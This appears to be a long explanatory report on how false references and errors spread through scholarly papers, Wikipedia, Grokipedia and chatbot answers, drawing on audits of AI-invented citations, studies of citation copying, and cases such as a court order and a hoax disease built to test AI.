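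There are no figures like Churilov's for these errors. A researcher can check thousands of package names automatically by looking up whether each one exists in a registry. Checking a function means finding out which version of the package the guide describes and examining that version. Checking a claim about behaviour usually means running the code. Researchers would also need to know which documentation AI wrote. There is no evidence, for instance, that AI wrote the faulty MikroORM instructions. They would also need a comparable set of guides written by people, since those contain such mistakes too.

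## References to papers that do not exist

Like a package name, a reference is easy to look up, so researchers have counted nonexistent ones across millions of papers. It is harder to find out where a false reference came from.

In early 2026, Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that an article in the International Dental Journal had cited his work. He did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed the journal as Nature. Its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, did not lead to the preprint. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026) that, according to a co-author of the dental article, an LLM had suggested the reference and it got into the draft by accident. The journal corrected it in March.

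Authors rarely confirm that a false reference came from AI. Researchers usually have only the published reference list, so they estimate AI's contribution from how the number of false references has changed over time.

### Measuring the increase since ChatGPT

The largest estimate comes from the audit of 111 million references that Zhao and colleagues completed in May 2026. They took the references from papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and on the preprint sites arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

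The researchers searched for each title in two scholarly databases and found matches for 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to set aside entries that were not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second attempt to extract the titles correctly reduced this to 1.54%, and the researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

Some references had failed all these checks before ChatGPT existed, because of unusual formatting or gaps in the databases. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted it from the later share:

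AI-invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from the years before LLMs

For example, if 1.0% of references were normally unmatched and 1.4% were unmatched in a later month, the estimate for that month would be 0.4%.

| Collection | Estimated AI-invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
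| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The audit covered only one in ten PubMed Central papers, so the figure for that collection is scaled up from the sample. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 AI-invented references in 2025, assuming the trends continued until December.

The subtraction would also attribute any other change since 2022 to AI. The increase appeared in all four collections and was larger in papers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing, which is good evidence that AI caused much of it. Across arXiv's subfields, the false-reference rate had a correlation of 0.44 with estimated AI use. But fields that adopted AI early, such as computer science, may also cite more new papers that the databases do not yet list, which could explain part of the correlation.

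Zhao and colleagues' method also misses some false references, because it checks only titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, confirmed 30 false references in 14 papers. Some of these references combined a real title with the names of well-known researchers who had not written it.

### Cases identified one by one

Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, became interested in the problem after nearly publishing a false reference. In a Chinese-language interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz describes using an AI tool to polish a commentary and then checking all the references. The journal's editor still found a nonexistent one that the tool had added.

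*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in The Lancet, reported an audit of 2.47 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The team counted a reference as fabricated if no publication had its title. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, this meant the title was missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers.

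| Publication date | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

These rates are from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. According to the article, the team used AI to distinguish fabricated titles from real ones that an author had shortened. Human reviewers checked a sample of the results, and Topaz gives the system's accuracy as 91%.

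The letter does not attribute all these references to AI. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Two authors' names appeared on eleven papers in the same surgical journal, on unrelated subjects such as gene editing and gut bacteria. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. This looks like the work of a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of ready-made articles. Paper mills may also use AI, so the two explanations overlap.

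### Why the estimates are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues report false references as a share of all references, while Topaz and colleagues report them per paper. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 false references per 10,000 papers. This is about 27 times the 51.3 per 10,000 papers that Topaz and colleagues found at the end of 2025.

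The most important reason is probably that the Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, a limitation that Practical Neurology mentions. PubMed gives these identifiers to the articles it lists, so a nonexistent article has none of its own. A false reference could enter the audit only if a person or software had attached another article's identifier to it. The team checked 97.1 million of the papers' more than 125 million references, and most of the false ones may have been among the other 28 million. For Zhao and colleagues' figure for August 2025 to be right, only about 1% of the references left out in a typical month would need to be false.

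The Lancet audit also measured precision but not recall. Nobody knows how many false references it missed, even among those it checked, so its count is best read as a minimum.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 1,400 false references per 10,000 papers may be too high. They conclude that many papers contain a few false references each. If so, roughly one paper in eight would contain at least one. But they also report that the share of PubMed Central papers with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by only 1.4 percentage points. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though they may describe different periods.

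Nature's journalists ran a smaller check with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software ranked just over 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear. Those 65 publications are about 1.6% of the full sample. If the rate were the same across that year's roughly seven million scholarly publications, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference.

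This share is seven times the Lancet audit's rate for 2025, even though the journalists did not check the other 3,900 publications by hand. The Lancet audit therefore almost certainly misses most cases. But the share is also far below one in eight, and hand checks have not yet confirmed a rate as high as Zhao and colleagues'.

### The sharp rise in mid-2024

Both audits found that the sharpest rise in false references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues suggest that this was a publishing delay, since a biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. Slow publication cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues saw a similar delay on preprint sites, where authors can post a paper within days.

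Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that AI tools changed. Early chatbots could only write references from memory, but later tools could search the web and assemble a bibliography, which may have encouraged authors to rely on them.

Digital Humanities Now reports that web search helps make references more reliable, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with web search still invented references. If a tool makes half as many mistakes per reference but authors use it for four times as many references, the number of mistakes doubles. Nobody has measured how much the error rate and the number of references have changed, so this explanation for the timing remains a guess.

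### What moderators and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's volunteer moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were AI-invented, several times the share in accepted ones. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected the manuscripts for other faults. But because they accept the great majority of submissions, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still reached the site.

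Journals appear to do little better. As described earlier, 85.3% of the false references in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions. But that set includes only preprints that a journal later published, so it leaves out any manuscript that an editor rejected because of its references and no other journal took.

Some editors do reject such manuscripts. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, told Naddaf and Quill that a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 were rejected for false references. Grounded AI says its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. The company benefits if publishers see a need for screening, but its figure is consistent with Johnston's experience. That figure and the 85.3% suggest that journals stop many false references by rejecting whole manuscripts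 but seldom notice those in the papers they accept. A rejected author can also submit the manuscript to a less careful journal.

Authors and reviewers may each be relying on someone else to check references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified references from AI. Yet 42% copied ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

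### What repeated misprints reveal about copying

The audits count false references but do not show how many authors copied them from other papers. Long before ChatGPT, two electrical engineers found a way to estimate this for misprints made by people.

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied citations to a famous 1973 physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page number or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two people are unlikely to mistype a page number in the same way, so the researchers concluded that most of the repeats came from copying another paper's reference list.

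Let *D* be the number of different misprints and *T* the total number. At least *T* − *D* authors repeated an error that somebody else had already made. If the other *D* authors all took the details from the original paper, the share of authors who did so is

*R* ≈ *D* / *T* = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

This means that about 77% copied the reference. However, some of the 45 may also have been copying and made a new mistake in the process. To allow for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled how misprints build up. Each new author finds the famous paper in someone else's reference list. The author consults the original with probability *R* and otherwise copies the entry. In either case, there is a small probability *M* of a new misprint. After *N* citations, about *N* × *M* different misprints should exist, along with all the copies of them. Solving the model for *R* gives

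*R* = (*D* / *T*) × (*N* − *T*) / (*N* − *D*) = 0.23 × 4,104 / 4,255 ≈ 0.22

This calculation assumes that the share of citations with a misprint has settled at a constant level. But the first citations were probably correct and misprints took time to accumulate. Correcting for that lowers *R* to 0.17.

In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined twelve well-known papers. The simple estimate of *R* ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, and a combined analysis put it at about 0.18. They concluded that authors copy 70% to 90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

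Critics pointed out that some misprints, such as swapping two neighbouring digits, are more likely than others. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that even if one misprint in 50 took a particular form, that form should appear about four times among 196 misprints, not 78 times. Authors can also repeat their own mistakes in later papers, and allowing for this raised the simple estimate of *R* from 23% to 29%. The citation database had introduced some of the errors too. When the researchers checked 88 apparent misprints against the original articles, 16 of the citations were correct there.

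A more serious objection is that people who copy a reference may still have read the paper. The title *Read before you cite!* implies that they have not, but Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science* objects that people may read a paper one day and take its publication details from elsewhere on another. The US Office of Research Integrity's newsletter, ORI (2003), mentions a physicist who thought that about half of citing authors had read the original, not a fifth.

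This objection does not weaken the evidence that authors copy references, which is all an error needs to spread. The 45 original misprints led to 151 repeats, for a total of 196 misprinted citations. Each had therefore produced an average of 0.77 more (151/196) by the time of the study, although the newest had had little time to be copied.

The nonexistent article that Elsevier used as a formatting example shows that an entirely false reference can spread in the same way. *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes clues that readers could have noticed. The second author seemed to have published nothing else, and the supposed journal had reached volume 163 in a field where a volume usually represents a year. The press covered the case widely in 2017, but authors kept citing the article. By 2019, it had more than 500 citations, according to *The phantom reference strikes again*.

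### Real papers that do not support the claim

A reference can also mislead readers when the cited paper exists but does not support the claim. Tay calls this citation unfaithfulness, to distinguish it from citing a nonexistent work. Detecting it requires reading the paper, not just looking up the title.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, showed how such citations can turn a doubtful claim into accepted knowledge. Many researchers believed that the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and recorded the 675 citations connecting them.

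Ten of the papers contained the most relevant experimental data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands of fibres. Later papers cited these ten studies 214 times, and 94% of those citations went to the four supportive ones.

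Review articles did much to spread the claim. A review summarises earlier research, and later authors often cite it instead of the original experiments. Greenberg traced every chain of citations that supported the claim and found that 95% of them passed through four reviews by one research group. This percentage is so high partly because a single new citation to a well-connected review adds every chain that continues from that review. The citation counts are easier to interpret. By 2007 there were 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones.

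Some authors also misreported their sources' findings. One study found no β amyloid in three of five patients, but three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim. Another suggested only that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later paper cited it to support the statement that they come first. Of the 37 citations for this point about timing, nine were to papers that did not discuss it.

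Greenberg did not test whether the claim about β amyloid was true, and one example does not show how common this is. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe another case, in which a paper introduced three distortions into a quotation from a book. Six of the seven later papers that repeated the quotation had all three. This is convincing evidence of copying, because six authors are very unlikely to make the same three changes independently.

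People made all these errors without AI, but an AI system that summarises papers could produce more of them. Zhao and colleagues believe that real citations attached to unsupported claims are already more common than nonexistent references. They did not measure how common these citations are, so their count of 146,932 excludes them.

### How a missing paper gets a record in Google Scholar

Google Scholar counts how often later works have cited each paper. Its software collects papers, extracts their references and tries to match each reference to a work it already has. Some references have no match, perhaps because the work is a printed book that Google has never scanned or because the author misspelled a name.

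In such cases, Google Scholar can create a record using only the details in the reference. It puts the label "[CITATION]" before the title, usually without a link, and shows how many papers cite the work. This is useful for real works that are not online. Tay's blog posts also have such records because scholars have cited them. But the software cannot distinguish a real book that is not online from an article that never existed. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates a record only after several papers cite a work, though Google has not confirmed this.

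A researcher who searches for a false reference may find a record with its title, authors and dozens of citations, and conclude that the paper must be real but hard to obtain. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two other large databases, do not appear to create records for false references. However, if their matching is too loose, they can count a false reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title.

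AI tools usually cannot read Google Scholar directly because it blocks automated visitors, but the false details can still reach them through other websites. For example, some publishers' pages put a library link beside each reference, and the link can open what looks like a catalogue entry for an item the reader can request. A chatbot can also find the papers that contain the reference, as happened when Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the nonexistent Williamson article. The paid version sometimes recognised the reference as false after finding a social media post about it, but its conclusion varied with the wording of the question.

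Zhao and colleagues found that records of this kind have multiplied since 2024. This further weakens their own audit, because it accepts a title that several papers have cited. Topaz and colleagues also searched Google Scholar and may have counted a citation-only record as a match. If so, both audits are most likely to miss the false references that have spread furthest.

### The article that Williamson did not write

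The missing article on education governance shows how hard it can be to reconstruct a reference's history. Williamson gives the full details of the first two versions:

| | Version in the manuscript | Version found by a web search |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Education governance and datafication | Education Governance and Datafication |
| Authors | Williamson | Williamson and Piattoeva |
| Journal | European Educational Research Journal | Education and Information Technologies |
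| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Volume and pages | 20(3), 279–296 | 27, 3515–3531 |

The two versions share only the title and Williamson's name, so neither is a simple copy of the other. An AI model could have invented each version separately, or it could have found the title online and made up the missing details.

Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. GPT-2 and GPT-3 already existed, but few scholars were using them to write papers. A person might have created the reference by confusing two real works, since Williamson and Piattoeva published together on related subjects in 2019 and 2020.

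But an author writing in 2019 would not normally cite an article from 2021 or 2022. The 2019 paper may have cited a version with an earlier date, or Google Scholar may have matched a reference to the authors' real work with the false record. The 2019 date may also be wrong, as Tay warns.

### Telling copying from reinvention

Simkin and Roychowdhury's method depends on two people rarely making the same misprint by chance. This condition does not hold for AI models, because they can give the same false reference to people who have never seen each other's work.

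Suppose 100 papers cite a nonexistent article in 20 different versions. The simple formula gives *R* = 20/100, which would mean that 80 of the authors copied the reference from another paper. But if chatbots gave the most common versions to many authors separately, the number who copied could be much lower, or even zero. This is plausible because the models in Churilov's tests often invented the same package names.

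False references also tend to use the names that appear most often in a model's training data. Among authors named in false references on arXiv, those whom Zhao and colleagues could link to real people had published 68.8% more papers than authors named in comparable genuine references. Models also tend to use certain names for people who do not exist. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes research that found the name Elena Vasquez particularly often in AI-generated text. Some of these names are listed as authors on whole AI-generated papers with real DOIs, so a reference to one of those papers would pass a check that the work exists.

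Rolling Stone reports that when Andrew Heiss, who teaches at Georgia State University, looked up false references in Google Scholar, he found dozens of published articles citing slight variations of the same invented studies. The variations may come from authors copying a reference and letting software reformat it, from similar models inventing them separately, or from both.

Small, arbitrary details can help show whether an author copied a particular false reference. Copying is likely if two papers share a false reference with the same misspelled surname and one cites the other, but not if they share only a plausible title and a famous author. The strongest evidence is an account from the person who added the reference, as in the case of the dental article. No study has yet used such details or accounts to estimate what share of AI-invented references later authors copied.

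### Reviews, clinical guidelines and a court order

Copying matters most when people use the result to make decisions. In medicine, papers usually influence decisions through reviews, which committees consult when they write treatment guidelines. Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, about 57% more than the 10.6 per 10,000 they found in other types of papers.

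However, reviews usually have longer reference lists. If they contain 57% more references than other papers, any one reference is equally likely to be false in both, and if they contain twice as many, a reference in a review is less likely to be false. Readers are more likely to encounter a false reference in a review, but the figures don't show that people who write reviews are more careless.

How a review uses the reference also matters. A systematic review searches for every relevant study and often combines their results. A nonexistent study has no results to add unless someone invents those too, so a false reference is more likely to support a background statement than to supply data. The research ethicists Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik propose treating nonexistent references as data fabrication when they serve as data for a review's conclusions.

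The Decoder reports the researchers' warning that false references could undermine clinical guidelines, but does not identify a guideline that contains one. No published work appears to trace a nonexistent reference through a review into a guideline. The closest example Zhao and colleagues mention is a US government report on children's health that contained fake citations, but that was a policy report, not guidance for doctors.

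False references have reached at least one official court decision. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier judgments, which courts may have to follow. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided in June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a trial judge's refusal to reopen a divorce. The judge's order relied on two court decisions that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in some American courts.

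When the wife pointed out the false cases, the lawyer responded with eleven more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. The appeal court cancelled the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that the lawyer had used AI but did not establish this. The false cases entered the order through a document that the judge adopted, but their origin is much less clear. No other court is known to have relied on the order before the appeal court cancelled it.

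## Encyclopedias, search engines and chatbots that cite one another

Readers can discover that a cited paper doesn't exist by looking it up. A false statement is harder to expose when its footnote leads to a real page that makes the same statement. Sometimes that page took the statement from the work that now cites it, which is called circular sourcing.

### How a claim comes to confirm itself

Suppose somebody adds a false, unsourced sentence to an encyclopedia. A journalist reads the entry and repeats the claim in a newspaper without saying where it came from. Later, an editor notices that the sentence has no source, searches for one and cites the newspaper article. Readers now see a claim with a respectable reference. The only sign of the circularity is that the encyclopedia's edit history shows the sentence is older than the article.

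In July 2008, a student named Dylan Breves edited the Wikipedia entry for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had made up the name as a joke, as Eric Randall reported in The New Yorker in 2014. The name later appeared in British newspapers and in a book from a university press, and the Wikipedia entry came to cite a 2010 newspaper article as evidence for it. By then people were using the name, so the claim had become partly true.

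Circular sourcing makes one source look like two. Suppose a typical source gets 5% of facts of some kind wrong. If two sources found a fact independently, both will be wrong about 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). If the second copied the first, both will be wrong 5% of the time, but a reader sees two footnotes in either case.

An AI system can write the false sentence, repeat it elsewhere, or find the repetition and present it as proof, as ChatGPT did with the article that Williamson never wrote.

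### Paid translations on Wikipedia

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) is a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of AI. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that 80 translators published 10,000 articles in three years, about half of them in the Spanish and Portuguese editions.

Under OKA's *Instructions for editors*, the translator chooses an article, copies its source code, including the references, and pastes it into an LLM, preferably Claude or ChatGPT. In the suggested prompt, the translator asks for a translation in Wikipedia's format and tells the model not to add text. The translator then pastes the result into a draft, proofreads it and checks every link and reference by hand. Most recruits have never edited Wikipedia. If part of the original has no sources, translators may leave it out or look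 for new sources themselves, which goes beyond translation.

Wikipedia editors found that some translators had not checked their AI translations. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu found that the page did not mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking only bad examples, and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs whose sources were about something else.

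An AI model may not have made all these mistakes. The translation could have copied a human error, such as a wrong page number, from the French article. Comparing each reference with the original would show whether the error was already there. Zimmermann describes the most serious case as a translator's decision to add material, including an irrelevant citation, and thinks the AI draft made that bad decision easier to miss.

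The editors allowed OKA's translations to continue, but decided that a translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if another example turns up. Editors may then delete that translator's work without checking each article, unless an experienced editor takes responsibility for it.

Zimmermann replied with figures from OKA's late-2025 study of 119 articles. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. Of their corrections, 74% addressed problems the AI had introduced and 26% addressed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. Zimmermann also reported that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 published articles for serious problems such as false citations.

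These figures show that the drafts need a careful human check, as Zimmermann acknowledges. They are weaker evidence about the published articles, because the study counted only the errors that translators caught, and an article gets flagged only if somebody looks closely at it. Lebleu found several errors after checking only a few articles, which suggests there are more. Outside editors could get a better estimate by checking every reference in a random sample of the 10,000 articles.

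Translators may also have had too little time. The 119 articles took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each, so a translator would finish four or five in a 40-hour week. An OKA job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and listed an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their length. Short articles take less time, but a translator who published 20 a week would have at most two hours for each. Zimmermann told 404 Media that there was no fixed quota and that some of the problem cases involved unusually fast work.

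OKA has since told its translators to leave out any sentence they cannot support with a source they have checked themselves. This should remove some older human errors as well as new ones from AI.

### English Wikipedia's rule on AI writing

In November 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using LLMs to create new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). A broader rule followed on 20 March 2026. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about LLM problems were overwhelming editors.

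Wikipedia's guideline *Writing articles with large language models* prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest small improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use LLMs to translate articles from other Wikipedia editions. Data Phoenix reports that translators must know both languages well enough to confirm the translation and must check the whole text for invented content and faulty citations.

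OKA's method is therefore still allowed if translators do the checking. The rule is also hard to enforce against anyone who hides their use of AI. Some people naturally write like an LLM, so under the guideline, style alone does not justify a penalty. Editors have to consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's other rules, which often means looking up its sources.

The guideline covers how editors produce their text, not who wrote the sources they cite. An editor can write every word by hand and still take a false claim from an AI-written website. Wikipedia has separate rules about which sources are reliable, but these rules help only if the editor recognises what kind of source the website is.

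Wikipedia's other language editions make their own rules, and the smallest ones have few editors to enforce them. In September 2025, volunteers who worked on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review they estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Nobody has audited those estimates, but if they are roughly right, readers of those languages are much more likely than readers of English to come across a mistranslation that no fluent speaker has checked.

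A supervised project can avoid some of this translation. The National Library of Wales set out to create 1,000 Welsh biographies of people in film, television and music, using AI under human oversight. It filled in the fact boxes from Wikidata, a database shared by Wikipedia's language editions, which already holds information in Welsh. A wrong birth date in Wikidata would still reach the Welsh article. But if the box reads the database each time the page loads, correcting the date there would fix every article that uses it, just as updating a package can fix many programs.

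### How much AI has changed Wikipedia

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's effect on existing articles is about 1% in some subject categories. This measures how much LLMs have changed the articles, not how many errors they have added. It would include changes made when an editor used an LLM to tidy a correct paragraph, but might miss a false date that an editor copied from a chatbot.

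The researchers also simulated how LLM edits to Wikipedia articles would affect AI systems that use them. One simulation suggested that a system that answers questions by retrieving text from the articles could become less effective. If a rewrite changes "at least 200 people" to "about 200 people", or leaves out a date, a system that relies on the passage may give a wrong answer or none, even if nobody deliberately inserted a falsehood.

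Circular sourcing can also affect tests of machine translation. Researchers score a translation system by comparing its output with reference translations, some of which come from Wikipedia. If an LLM influenced those references, a system may score higher for making the same choices as that LLM, even if its translations are no better. In another simulation, Huang and colleagues found that this could inflate scores and change which system appears to be best.

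The simulations show what could happen if Wikipedia contained more AI-altered text than it seems to now. Zimmermann mentions another concern, an 8% fall in Wikipedia's human traffic as AI tools increasingly use it directly. That leaves fewer people who might notice and correct mistakes.

### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Wikipedia's volunteers are trying to limit AI-written text. Its newest rival, Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, consists largely of articles generated by xAI's language model Grok. Fortune (2025) counted 885,279 articles on the second day. Many were based on Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying. *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) describes the site as a spin-off of Wikipedia produced with less care over sources and accuracy.

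The journalist Bill Adair checked two Grokipedia entries for *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). He found 32 errors in the 5,600-word entry about himself. Wikipedia's 700-word entry on him had no errors, so the mistakes must have come from Grok or from the other websites it used. Only seven looked like details that Grok had made up.

The second entry combined Adair's career with that of a baseball player and coach of the same name, who died in 2002. It described 19 years in minor league baseball followed by a Pulitzer Prize for journalism. Checking each fact against its source might not expose this kind of mistake, because the source could be accurate about the other Bill Adair. Both entries were labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

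Two entries about people with the same name are far too few to give an error rate. In a larger study from Trinity College Dublin, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared nearly 18,000 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's were longer but had fewer references per word. Some pairs were very similar, while others differed sharply. In the pairs that differed, Grokipedia cited news sources further to the political right.

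Fewer references per word give readers less to check, though they do not mean that more of the statements are false. The quality of the references also matters. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes an analysis by the publication Indicator, which found that nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles relied on blacklisted sources, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's.

DiResta, who studies online misinformation, also found that Grokipedia's original entry about her work included the false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She presents this as an example of hallucination, but also explains that other people had already published the claim and names the commentator it came from. Grok had therefore repeated a human falsehood rather than invented one, and the entry made it look like an encyclopedia fact.

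For several months in 2026, Grokipedia did not accept even obvious corrections. In August, DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* that the site had stopped processing suggested changes. According to PPC Land, this left 13,002 suggestions waiting. Several users had asked the site to mention that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public in June, but the SpaceX entry did not change. Two of Grok's own accounts, which stopped submitting requests in the spring, had made 57.8% of the edit requests in the researchers' data. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

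### How often chatbots cite Grokipedia

Ahrefs, which sells data on web traffic and search results, has published the largest counts of chatbot citations. Storyboard18 reports Ahrefs's figures for ChatGPT from early 2026, and Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports the combined figures for several AI services that Ahrefs published in March.

| Measure | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
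| ChatGPT responses that cited it, from 13.6 million prompts | 263,000 | 2.9 million (English edition) |
| Citations across several AI services, March 2026 | 356,200 | 24.9 million |
| Citations per page, March 2026 | 0.48 | 6.69 |

ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in about 1.9% of the responses and English Wikipedia in about 21%, a ratio of 1 to 11. In the March figures, the ratio is 1 to 70. The later count includes Google's AI search services, which supplied most of Wikipedia's citations, so the change in ratio does not show that chatbots had begun citing Grokipedia less.

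Profound, a marketing firm, gives a far lower estimate, with Grokipedia receiving 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations a day. The figures differ partly because Ahrefs measured the share of responses, and one response can contain many citations. But even with ten citations per response, Ahrefs' figure would equal about 0.2% of citations, at least ten times Profound's estimate. The two companies probably also used different kinds of questions. Grokipedia appears mostly in answers to obscure or very specific questions, so a sample with many of those would give a higher figure.

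Wikipedia remains much more important than Grokipedia. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, an updated Ahrefs ranking (Ong, 2025), lists Wikipedia and Reddit among ChatGPT's top sources. An error in a well-read Wikipedia article could therefore reach far more chatbot users than one in the matching Grokipedia article, though Wikipedia's readers are also more likely to correct it.

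### When a citation passes on an error

A chatbot can cite a faulty article and still give a correct answer, because most of the article may be right. The number of answers that pass on an error is roughly

answers that cite the site × share whose cited passage is wrong × share of those that repeat the mistake

Ahrefs measured only the first of these. If, for illustration, 5% of the cited passages were wrong and ChatGPT repeated half of the mistakes, about 6,600 of the 263,000 responses would include an error from Grokipedia. The real percentages are unknown. The responses cited about 95,000 different Grokipedia pages, an average of fewer than three responses per page, so an error on a typical page would have reached very few responses.

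CCStartup (2026) reports that the Guardian asked ChatGPT, then using the model GPT-5.2, about the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving in a libel trial. ChatGPT repeated debunked claims about Evans and cited Grokipedia for them. However, Gizmodo notes that ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked about subjects on which the site was known to be misleading.

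This difference makes sense because a search on a famous controversy finds many good sources, while Grokipedia may have one of the few pages that answer a question about a minor detail of a historian's life, and fewer people will have checked that page. Yasseri and Mohammadi drew their sample from Wikipedia's most-edited pages, so they did not examine the obscure subjects for which chatbots seem to rely on Grokipedia most.

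How a chatbot presents the source also affects how much readers trust it. In beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, says Google's AI Overviews usually list Grokipedia as one of several supplementary sources, while ChatGPT often places it among the first.

Sources cited together may not be independent. Ahrefs compared 10,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on the same subjects and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.791, where 1 is a perfect match. If Grokipedia copied a mistake from Wikipedia, a chatbot that cites both sites would seem to have confirmed it. Everything-PR points out that Ahrefs did not test whether errors pass from one site to the other. One test would be to collect mistakes that Wikipedia's editors corrected after October 2025 and count how many remain in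 Grokipedia.

### A disease that does not exist

Researchers can follow a false statement more easily if they invent it themselves, because any later mention must come from their version. Publishers used this method long before AI. The 1975 New Columbia Encyclopedia included a biography of a person who never existed, so that its publisher could catch anyone who copied the entry.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease to test AI. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania, a condition that supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people exposed to blue light from screens. The team left many clues that it was a hoax, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*. The lead author's name meant "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements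 thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that it was made up.

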